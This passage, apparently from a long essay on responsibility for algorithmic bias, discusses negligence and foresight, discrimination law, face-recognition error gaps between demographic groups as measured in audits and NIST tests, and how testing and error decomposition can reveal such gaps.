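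Ana doesn't know about the gap until someone tests the software by accent. She is still negligent, because anyone in the field knows that speech software has trouble with accents, and she could have found the gap by listening to a sample of recorded calls. Her ignorance would be a good excuse if speech software had never had such trouble and she had no practical way to check. If she suspects a problem but avoids looking because a bad result would delay the launch, she is wilfully blind. Feinberg counts this as a form of negligence, although it comes close to recklessness.

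Then Ana runs the test and sees the gap. Fifty calls is a small sample, but 15 misses are compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 44%, and even 19% is nearly five times the rate for everyone else. She has done nothing wrong by learning this, but she can no longer say that she didn't know. Whether she is excused now depends on what she does. She could improve the model, send callers with accents straight to a nurse, or hold back the release. If she hides the result from the hospital, she won't be excused, though its staff will be because they didn't know about the gap.

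Finally, suppose Ana knows about the gap and releases the model anyway. She can't plead ignorance, so she needs a justification. If the hospital's overworked nurses had been missing 40% of all urgent calls, the model would help even callers with accents, and releasing it might be the right decision. But with the model handling most calls, the nurses might have time to take every call from someone with an accent and miss only 2 of the 50 urgent ones. If Ana knows this and still has the model handle everyone, she is reckless, even though she wants every patient to get help, because she causes about 13 avoidable misses a month.

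### When an organisation should have realised

Laurence Tratt also raised the issue of foresight when he asked when an organisation should have realised that it was encoding a bias. In *A discussion of discussions on AI bias*, Tratt was inclined to excuse programmers who hadn't thought of houses without numbers, while Luu put the burden on organisations to catch such biases.

Tratt and Luu can both be right, because Tratt describes what a programmer can foresee and Luu describes what an organisation can. The programmer who wrote the address form may be blameless. But the company knew in general that its forms would fail some people, so it is at fault if it gave them no way to report the problem. Once somebody has reported it, the company also knows about the specific problem and no longer has an excuse.

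No process will catch every bias. Luu thinks that even a company that takes diversity seriously will cover two or three kinds of difference and neglect hundreds or thousands of others. It is therefore fairer to judge an organisation by its process than by whether any bias got through.

Many organisations seem to fall short even of that. A fraud model at Uber wrongly banned the former manager of the company's payments team. Nobody could work out why, and after six months staff added the account to a list of exceptions. The anonymous founder of an AI start-up told Luu about running a basic check on several programs that split text into pieces for language models. Their results differed so much that it looked as if "nobody ever even looked once".

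Luu also suggests that this happens because customers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper products and new features to quality, so careful companies lose business. A company might therefore argue that it took as much care as its competitors. In 1932 a US appeals court rejected this kind of defence in a case about the tugboat *T. J. Hooper*. The tugs had no working radios and missed a storm warning. Most tug owners didn't provide radios either, but the court still found these owners at fault, because an entire industry can be negligent.

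### Calling an error a bug

Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote the 1996 classification of bias in computer systems, also argued that year that society was losing the ability to hold anyone accountable for harm done by computers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper Nissenbaum co-wrote, restate the argument and apply it to machine learning. Nissenbaum had identified four barriers to accountability:

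- So many people work on a system that it is hard to tell who caused the harm.
- Programmers describe errors as "bugs", as if they were natural hazards of any large system.
- People blame the computer.
- Software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them.

The point about bugs weakens the deflationary version of the technical-competence view, which treats a failure as a technical flaw that calls for repair but not for blame. If a flaw was unavoidable, nobody acted wrongly. But someone has to find out whether it was, and calling it a bug can make that inquiry seem unnecessary. Also, as debugging tools improve, an error that programmers once accepted as unavoidable can come to look careless.

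Machine learning makes the excuse more plausible, because every model makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detection system with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can dismiss each wrong diagnosis as one of the errors they predicted. If accuracy drops well below 94% in use, they can call that a bug instead of admitting that they were negligent or that the model generalises poorly.

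This excuse is especially weak when the errors are concentrated in one group. Suppose the system makes the expected 60 errors in 1,000 patients, but 40 of them affect the 100 patients with dark skin. The total matches what the developers promised, yet the error rate is 40% for those patients and about 2% for everyone else. No patient in the smaller group would have understood "94% accurate" to mean a 40% error rate for people like them.

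Luu uses "bug" for the opposite purpose, to insist that something is wrong and that the company should fix it. Nissenbaum therefore objects to using the word as a reason to stop asking who was at fault, not to the word itself.

Blaming the computer can have the same effect. When Stanford Hospital drew up its first list of staff to receive COVID-19 vaccines, it left out junior doctors who worked directly with COVID-19 patients and included senior staff who saw no patients. Stinson notes that the hospital's trustees blamed the algorithm.

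### Outrage at algorithms and at people

Experiments suggest that people react more mildly to discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies about sex discrimination in hiring for *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. Their participants included Americans recruited online, a nationally representative British sample and employees of Norwegian technology firms. The researchers preregistered every study except the one in Norway.

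In the first study, 240 Americans read about either a human resources specialist or an algorithm that rated applicants' résumés from one to five stars and discriminated against women. The story was based on the screening tool that Amazon abandoned. Participants judged how far prejudice had motivated the decisions, and how objective and discriminatory the decisions were. The researchers chose a sample large enough to give them a 95% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which psychologists consider medium-sized. Later studies measured outrage, attitudes toward the company and views on its legal liability.

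Across the studies, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. They reacted this way because they saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's decisions. A company also got less credit for reducing inequality when an algorithm did it instead of employees.

Other research has found similar reactions outside hiring. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024) describes an experiment in which customers of an insurer learned that either a sales manager or an algorithm had set its prices. When prices varied by demographic group, customers considered them fairer and were more likely to buy if an algorithm had set them. This difference did not appear when prices varied with time and demand. *For Me or Against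 Me?* reports that people also react less negatively to an unfavourable decision about themselves when it comes from AI, because they think AI is fairer.

The participants in the hiring studies were right that an algorithm has no prejudice. But the company chose to use it, and the women it rejected were no better off than if a prejudiced manager had rejected them, so the lack of such a manager is a poor reason to hold the company less responsible. Bigman and colleagues warn that milder reactions could weaken collective action against discrimination. People may react differently to a real scandal than to a short written story, but the results give little support to Stewart Baker's worry that people are too quick to moralise about software.

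### Intent and effect in discrimination law

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination claim. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, and requires proof of intent. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, and requires no proof of intent.

The US Supreme Court established the second kind in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The power company had openly restricted Black workers to its lowest-paid department. When the Civil Rights Act made that illegal, the company began requiring a high school diploma or passing scores on two general tests for better jobs. In North Carolina, 34% of white men but only 12% of Black men had finished high school, and the company couldn't show that either requirement measured the ability to do the work. The court acknowledged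 that the company had paid most of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school, which suggested it meant no harm, but ruled that "good intent or absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem" such requirements.

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, DC, challenged a test of verbal skills that Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. They relied on the Constitution instead of the Civil Rights Act, and they lost. The Supreme Court held that an unequal effect doesn't by itself violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, although it can be evidence of a discriminatory purpose. Whether intent matters can therefore depend on which law the victim relies on.

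Austin's distinction fits disparate impact closely. An employer can justify a practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, though the employer may still lose if it refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less harm. It can't offer the excuse that it meant well. Good intentions do affect the remedy. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, workers can win compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, but courts can order back pay and a change of practice whether or not the discrimination was intentional.

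The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate this liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on discrimination at work, then moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its rules against practices with a disparate impact in programmes it funds.

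An executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, and the 1991 act wrote disparate impact in employment into federal law. Workers can therefore still sue, but they have to find their own lawyers and evidence. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a job applicant's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday, which sells screening software to employers, but allowed the applicant's disparate-impact claims, which don't require proof of intent.

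Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, even unintentionally. California's employment regulations have explicitly applied disparate impact to automated decision systems since October 2025, and New Jersey adopted general rules on disparate impact in December 2025. A company's liability for unintended harm therefore depends partly on where the harmed person lives.

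### Liability without intent

Other areas of law have long imposed liability without proof of intent. According to FindLaw's *Avoiding Tort Claims for Defective Hardware & Software*, a person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the breach caused provable damage. Professionals such as doctors have to meet the standard of their profession. Early US cases did not apply a professional standard to software providers, but in 1989 an appeals court let a jury decide whether one provider had shown the necessary skill and care. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove negligence.

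The EU's new product liability directive extends strict liability to software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts can take into account the specific needs of the people it was meant for. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This resembles the excuse of blameless ignorance, but it is much stricter because it depends on what anyone could have known, not on what the manufacturer knew.

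The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data. Discrimination alone isn't grounds for a claim. A patient injured because an oximeter misreads dark skin might receive compensation, but someone unfairly rejected by a hiring model would have to rely on discrimination law.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest treating an AI program as a risky agent that acts for the people who design and use it. Much of the law makes liability depend on what someone intended or believed. Since AI programs have no intentions, companies could escape liability by giving them work that people used to do. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, courts would either attribute intentions to the program or, more often, ask whether the designers and users took reasonable care to reduce the risk. A company shouldn't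 get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

That principle would matter most where a victim has to prove intent. Suppose a company replaces a manager who deliberately rejects women with a model that learned to do the same from past decisions. The women the manager rejected would have had a claim of disparate treatment against the company, but those the model rejects may have no such claim, because nobody intends to reject them. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the company would have to show that it took reasonable care to find and prevent the problem, so its good intentions would count only to the extent that it had acted on them.

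## Whether better engineering closes the gap: face recognition from 2018 to 2026

On the technical-competence view, a gap between groups is a defect like any other, so it should shrink once developers measure it and work on it. Face recognition is a good test of this prediction because outsiders have repeatedly measured many companies' errors by group.

### The 2018 audit and its follow-up

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Microsoft and IBM sold two of them, and the Chinese company Megvii sold the third, Face++. Existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so the researchers built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point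 scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. These are the error rates from spring 2017:

| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

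Darker women made up 21% of the test set but accounted for 61% to 72% of each program's errors. Looking at sex or skin type alone would have hidden part of the problem. Face++, for example, was more accurate on darker men than on any other group.

Photo quality can't fully explain the gap. To check whether the African parliaments had published worse photographs, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker women in this subset and nobody else. The audit doesn't establish the cause, but Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data.

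The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names the following February. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. By then all three companies had released new versions, IBM within 66 days and the others within about six months. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 points, and by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men, because the earlier versions had made almost no errors on them.

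As the technical-competence view predicts, the companies cut the errors on the worst-served group within months while also improving overall accuracy. They hadn't received the test photographs, so they couldn't simply have tuned their programs to them.

The follow-up also tested two companies that the first audit hadn't named. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of the darker women and Kairos's 22.5%, similar to the named companies' results the year before. This comparison is weak evidence that public embarrassment caused the named companies' repairs, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we don't know how much either had improved since, and the researchers had picked both for particular reasons, such as Amazon's sales to police. The timing and pattern of the repairs are better evidence, because general progress in the field would probably not have helped darker women so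 much, so soon after an audit that singled them out. Stewart Baker argues that treating such gaps as a sign of racism doesn't lead people to expect technical improvements. But all three named companies made such improvements within months of an audit that presented the gaps as a question of fairness.

### Two kinds of error and two kinds of use

People often cite *Gender Shades* as a study of face recognition, but labelling a face as male or female is a different task. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, make this point in a study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests such software. A face-recognition program works in three steps:

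1. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers that describes the face.
2. The program compares two such lists and gives them a similarity score.
3. If the score reaches a threshold that the system's owner has set, the program treats the photographs as showing the same person.

A false match (a false positive) links photographs of two different people, while a false non-match (a false negative) fails to link two photographs of the same person. Raising the similarity threshold for a match produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches. Almost every system applies the same threshold to everybody because it cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the picture.

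The program can make a one-to-one check, as when a phone decides whether to unlock for its owner, or a one-to-many search, which compares one face with a whole database. The harm depends on both the error and the use:

| Use | False match | False non-match |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone or passing a passport gate | An impostor gets in | The right person is delayed, but can usually try again |
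| Searching for a suspect or a banned customer | An innocent person may face accusation, eviction or detention | The person sought escapes notice |

There are exceptions. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides updated in December 2025, gives the example of a casino that uses face recognition to spot big spenders and might give free hospitality to someone it wrongly matches.

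Searches are also more prone to false matches, because every entry in the database is another chance to make one. Suppose a program compares a face with each entry separately. If each comparison with a stranger has a probability f of a false match, and the database contains N strangers, then

probability of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

In practice, N is closer to the number of people in the database who share the searched person's sex, age and origin, because most false matches are between similar people. The table below uses two false match rates that NIST measured for young men from different countries.

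| Similar people in the database | If f is 1 in 24,000 | If f is 1 in 1,550 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 34% | 99.8% |

An operator with a large database would set a stricter threshold than the one used for these rates. But the table shows how an error rate that looks negligible in a one-to-one check can become a serious problem in a search.

### NIST's 2019 study

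Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so for the other photographs the team used country of birth instead, limiting the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

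False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the application photographs, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the most false matches, and Eastern Europeans had the fewest. Women had two to five times as many as men. In the US mugshots, American Indians had the highest rate, and Black and Asian people also had elevated rates.

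False non-matches followed a less regular pattern. Black people had the lowest rate in the mugshots, which police take with a standard set-up designed to work for every race. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean tended to have higher rates than others. A group can therefore have the lowest rate of one error and a high rate of the other. Grother and colleagues complain that most published reports covered only false non-matches.

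Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces, which reversed the usual pattern. This is good evidence against the idea that East Asian faces are inherently harder to tell apart. It also fits Yann LeCun's claim that a model's bias comes mainly from its data, since Chinese companies probably trained their models on more East Asian faces. But NIST tested finished products without retraining them or investigating causes, so a developer's location is only a rough guide to its training data.

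Some developers had already solved the problem for searches without sacrificing accuracy. The study found no detectable difference in false matches between groups for several search algorithms, including ones from the French company Idemia and the Japanese company NEC. The NEC algorithm was also, on many measures, the most accurate that NIST had tested. According to the agency's announcement, reproduced in Price (2019), *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, the most equitable search algorithms were among the most accurate, although others produced more false matches for Black women.

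The Security Industry Association (2020), an industry group, pointed out that only four of the 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. That is slightly reassuring for one-to-one checks, but not for searches that compare one face with many. At a rate of 1%, a search that compared a face with just 500 similar strangers would have a 99% chance of at least one false match.

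The study also suggests why the gaps in false matches had survived. NIST had been giving developers results by group since 2017, hoping that they would fix the differences. But developers' main incentive in NIST's tests was to reduce the overall rate of false non-matches, which decided their ranking. A program could rank well even if it confused women from the same region with one another. NIST said it would start reporting results in a way that pushed developers towards equal false match rates.

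### What had changed by 2026

Face recognition has become far more accurate overall. Baker cites a 2012 study in which the best commercial systems found the right match about 94.5% of the time for men, white people and the middle-aged, but 89.5% of the time for women and 88.7% for Black people. By 2018, NIST reported error rates below 0.2% for the best algorithms on good photographs. The two tests differed, so the figures show that accuracy improved but not exactly how much.

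In *Face Recognition*, a talk given in June, Grother (2026) describes "broad durable gains" since then. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while two from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. In a search Grother ran, ten current algorithms found the speaker's 2004 portrait in a database with 12 million other people, using later photographs that included one in full profile. The remaining errors mostly involve very poor pictures, ageing over long periods, children and injuries, though Grother lists demographic differences among the caveats.

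Those differences are still large for some products. Grother reports how often one recent algorithm falsely matched men aged 20 to 35 with other men from the same country. The rate was one in 24,000 comparisons for men born in Poland and one in 1,550 for men born in Ghana, about 15 times as high. The rate for men born in Vietnam was nearly as high as Ghana's. When the algorithm compared Ghanaian men with Polish men, it made a false match at most about once in a million comparisons. The errors therefore occur between people who resemble one another, and a test that paired strangers at random would detect few of them.

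In one search example from the agency's December 2025 slides, an algorithm produced about 19 times as many false matches for West African women as for Eastern European women. In another, East Asian women had about 200 times as many, while in a third, no group had more than three times the rate of Eastern European women. NIST warns that these ratios depend partly on who is in the database. Its test database contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had over three times as many chances of a false match. On the simple model above, adjusting for this would still leave a gap of about 60 times per comparison. The database contained only 10,675 West African women, so their 19-fold gap in searches implies a larger gap of about 50 times per comparison. These are rough estimates, because some search algorithms don't treat each comparison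 separately.

The slides can't show whether the typical gap has narrowed, because they present selected examples and the photographs differ from those of 2019, but the gap clearly hasn't disappeared. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that gaps also persist in the agency's September results for one-to-one checks.

Face recognition has improved greatly while gaps between groups have persisted, partly because of how NIST measures them. According to *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same overall false match rate, 3 in 100,000, and then compares groups. Because the threshold fixes that rate, a better algorithm makes fewer false non-matches in this test, not fewer false matches. An operator using a good algorithm can reduce false matches by raising the threshold, without missing many more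 people. If the operator keeps the old false match rate instead, the system misses fewer people, but those most often mistaken for others are no better off.

So the technical-competence view is right that engineers can close these gaps, since some developers had done it for searches by 2019. But a gap won't necessarily close by itself as the technology matures. Seven years after the first audit's follow-up, a buyer could still choose between an algorithm with a threefold difference and one with a difference many times larger.

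### What the border figures measure

Baker's best evidence that the problem has largely gone away comes from US Customs and Border Protection, which compares travellers' faces with their passport photographs. According to Baker, the agency's error rate for women fell from 1.7% in a 2017 pilot to 0.2% in 2019, below the rate for men. The agency doesn't record travellers' race, but it found that their country of citizenship had a "negligible" effect on accuracy. Better lighting and other practical changes had reduced differences by age and sex, but some remained.

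This success came in daily use rather than in a laboratory. It also fits NIST's explanation that false non-matches depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. Too little light can make a dark-skinned person hard to recognise, too much can do the same to a fair-skinned person, and a camera at the wrong height causes problems for very tall or very short people. An agency that controls the camera can fix all of these without changing the algorithm.

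Grother and colleagues at NIST had found more false non-matches in border photographs of people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The two findings are compatible, because NIST tested many algorithms on pictures taken under poor conditions, whereas the border agency reported on its own system after improving the conditions. Citizenship is also an imperfect stand-in for race, so a comparison of countries wouldn't show a gap between Black and white Americans.

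The more serious limitation is that these figures appear to describe false non-matches. Almost everyone at a passport gate is using their own passport, so ordinary operation provides few chances to observe a false match. NIST found the largest differences between groups in false matches. These occur even in excellent photographs, mainly because the algorithm isn't good enough at telling similar faces apart, so better lighting won't reduce them much.

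Baker argues that being harder to recognise shouldn't lead to more wrongful arrests, since a system that fails to find a match accuses nobody. That is a good answer to the 2012 study, which measured missed matches. But it doesn't address the gaps in false matches, which NIST had published more than two years before Baker's essay and which the essay doesn't mention. Baker concedes that one-to-many searches are a harder test than a passport check.

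### Police searches and the choice of threshold

Baker also says that face-recognition software reports a match only when the estimated probability is high, often 95%, but many police searches don't work that way. NIST explains that in an investigation the operator may set the threshold to zero, so that the program always returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, for an officer to review. If the person in the picture isn't in the database, all of the candidates are wrong. The algorithm's false match rate then makes no difference, and avoiding a misidentification depends entirely on the officer. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at this task, even with unlimited time, and that their accuracy can vary with their own race and sex and those of the people in the photographs.

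Where police do set a threshold, a figure such as 95% can mislead them. NIST warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean there is a 95% chance of having found the right person. Each developer uses its own scale, which can change from one version to the next. The same score can also mean different things for different groups, since a score that very few pairs of Polish strangers reach may be much more common among pairs of Ghanaian strangers.

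The British police have had to make this choice knowing about the gap. They search the Police National Database, which includes photographs of people taken in custody, for faces from sources such as security cameras. In December 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published tests of the search algorithm by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. At a low threshold setting, these were the shares of searches that wrongly returned a match for someone who wasn't in the database:

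| Group | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The figure for Black people as a group obscures a nearly 25-fold difference between men and women, much as overall error rates obscured the results for darker-skinned women in 2017.

Police leaders had learned of the bias before the tests became public. According to internal documents obtained by journalists, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed this decision the following month, after police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

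That fall overstates what the police lost, because some of the missing matches would have been of the wrong person, though nobody can tell how many from these two percentages alone. A stricter threshold probably did lose the police some correct identifications, and solving crimes also matters to Black women. There was a case for the lower setting, perhaps combined with stricter rules about what officers may do with a match. But the forces knew about the gap, so they needed to show that the extra leads were worth the extra false matches, including to the people who were falsely matched.

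Engineering can make this choice easier. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests, and that it planned to try it in 2026. Such an algorithm may let the police keep most of their leads without exposing one group to many more false matches. Until they replaced the old algorithm, though, the size of the gap depended on a setting that the police had changed before and could change again.

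The other safeguard is to know the algorithm before using it. Grother and colleagues make this the responsibility of the system's owner, who they say should test the actual algorithm on their own photographs, because an average over many products doesn't describe any one of them. They also note that no one had ever formally specified, for any biometric application, how large a difference between groups was tolerable. Without such a limit, a police force that finds a gap has to weigh the leads it gets against the false suspicion the system causes, and it would probably favor the leads because it can count them and the suspicion falls on other people.

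## Whether testing could have revealed the failure

British police leaders knew about the gap in their search algorithm because a laboratory had measured it. Ignorance does not excuse developers who never looked for a gap if a reasonable test would have revealed it.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a developer tries a model on 30 people from one group and it makes no errors. If the true error rate for that group is e, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − e)³⁰. That is about 4% when e is 10%, but 21% when e is 5%. The developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 10%, but can't say much more. For n people, setting (1 − e)ⁿ equal to 5% gives

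highest plausible error rate ≈ 3/n

which is 10% for 30 people, 1% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials that report no serious side effects, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also applies to subgroups. A trial of 3,000 people could therefore find no harm at all and still leave room for a 10% rate of harm in a group that supplied only 30 of them.

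Comparing two groups can take many more people. The table shows roughly how many people a tester needs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

| True error rates | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 3% and 30% | 30 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |

A developer has little excuse for missing a gap between failure rates of 3% and 30%, because a test on about 60 people would probably reveal it. Even a careful developer could miss a gap between 1% and 2%.

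Even a large dataset can contain few of the patients needed to measure how often a model misses an illness, because only patients who have the illness count. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a program that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of their four sites, MetroHealth in Cleveland, supplied just over a year of records, covering 103,818 hospital visits. Asian patients made 1,200 of those visits, only 30 of which involved sepsis. The researchers set the program to catch 60% of all sepsis cases. If it caught 18 of those 30 cases, also 60%, the true share for Asian patients could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

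### When attributes combine

The shortage gets worse when testers combine attributes. With n yes-or-no attributes there are 2ⁿ possible groups, so 3 attributes make 8 groups, 10 make 1,024 and 20 make more than a million. Testing 300 people in each of 1,024 groups would take 307,200 people, even if every group were equally easy to find.

Testing one attribute at a time takes less work but can miss a large gap. Suppose a model errs on 10% of older men and younger women, and on 30% of older women and younger men. If the four groups are the same size, the error rate is 20% for men, women, older people and younger people, so the gap appears only when age and gender are tested together.

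Even a very large collection can leave few cases for testing a model on a small group. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston, 1.5% of them from Asian women. The researchers held out 15% of the images for testing, and 3.4% of all the images showed a collapsed lung. If Asian women had the condition at the same rate as everyone else, the test set would contain about 27 images of Asian women with a collapsed lung. Split into four age bands, that would be about seven per band.

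Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model treats 1,024 groups identically and a tester checks each at the usual 5% significance level, about 51 will, by chance, appear to differ.

Nobody can fairly blame a developer for not testing every combination of demographic traits, but a developer can use what is already known to choose which ones to test. Buolamwini and Gebru tested just four combinations of skin type and gender, starting from a known shortage of darker-skinned faces in photo collections.

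### Bias, variance and noise

Once a test has found a gap, the developer needs to know what would close it. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides each group's error into three parts. To define them, the paper considers what would happen if the same kind of model were trained many times, each time on a fresh sample of people.

- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs, because people with identical inputs can have different outcomes.
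- Bias, in yet another statistical sense, is the extra error of the typical model compared with the best possible one.
- Variance is the extra error that arises because any single model differs from the typical one, depending on which people happened to be in its training sample.

Writing N, B and V for these parts, the gap between two groups is the size of

(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)

This decomposition applies unchanged to squared error. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the noise and variance terms need extra weights, because departing from the typical model's answer improves the result wherever that answer is wrong.

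| Main source of the gap | Typical cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model is too simple to fit both groups | A more flexible model |
| Variance | One group supplied few examples | More examples from that group |
| Noise | The inputs predict the outcome less well in one group | Better or additional measurements |

Developers can roughly separate these sources by training on increasing amounts of their data and plotting each group's error. The part of the gap that shrinks as the data grows is mostly variance. To look for bias, they can compare different kinds of model, since noise is the same for all of them.

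Chen and colleagues used a dataset of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Their model missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut this gap by 40%, and the researchers estimated that it would settle at about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. The model also wrongly classed 11.1% of lower-earning men as high earners, against 3.3% of lower-earning women. The researchers estimated that this gap would stay at about 8 points however much data of the same kind they collected.

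They then looked for the group for which the model's errors were most unequal. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. The difference was much smaller in other occupations. This may be because the recorded facts explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, recording more detail about managers' jobs might help.

The team also predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from their clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, though they made up only 3.4% of the total and white patients made up 71%, so a small share of the data doesn't always mean worse results. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Some of that range is probably due to chance, because the full dataset, including patients without cancer, had only about 570 Asian patients.

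This method helps to judge the common defence that the model is already as accurate as it can be. If the gap comes from noise, no model using the same inputs can close it without making worse predictions for someone. But the developer may still have been able to collect other inputs. The method also treats the recorded outcomes as correct, so it can't expose a bad proxy label.

### Models that tie on the test

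Several models can also score equally well on a test but behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out data.

They trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions differed only in the random numbers used in training. On the standard test, their correlation with human judgements ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each version treated a sentence about a doctor, say, as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. A version's score on the standard test was almost no help in predicting how heavily it relied on gender. Across professions, the correlation between a version's gender associations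 and the share of women in each job in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

The team trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their performance varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two models that gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras gave noticeably different ones for the new camera.

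The accuracy of ten models that identify skin conditions seemed to vary more within some skin types than overall. Chance could explain most of this extra variation, except perhaps for one medium-brown skin type with 798 test images. The paper rightly presents this result as exploratory, since one moderately unusual result among four skin types is not surprising.

The ten models don't all fail in the same way, as they should if the failures came only from a mismatch between the training data and real use. A developer can therefore train several models, test each under the conditions expected in use, and discard the ones that do badly. This costs more than training one model, and the developer has to anticipate the new camera in order to test for it.

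### The Epic sepsis model

Wong and colleagues tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software. The original, released in 2018, failed outside Epic's own tests. Epic had built and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Epic's own figures as 76% to 83% on a measure where a coin toss scores 50%.

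In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported a score of 63% on 38,455 stays at the Michigan researchers' own hospital. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. It raised alerts for 18% of patients, and only about one alert in eight was right.

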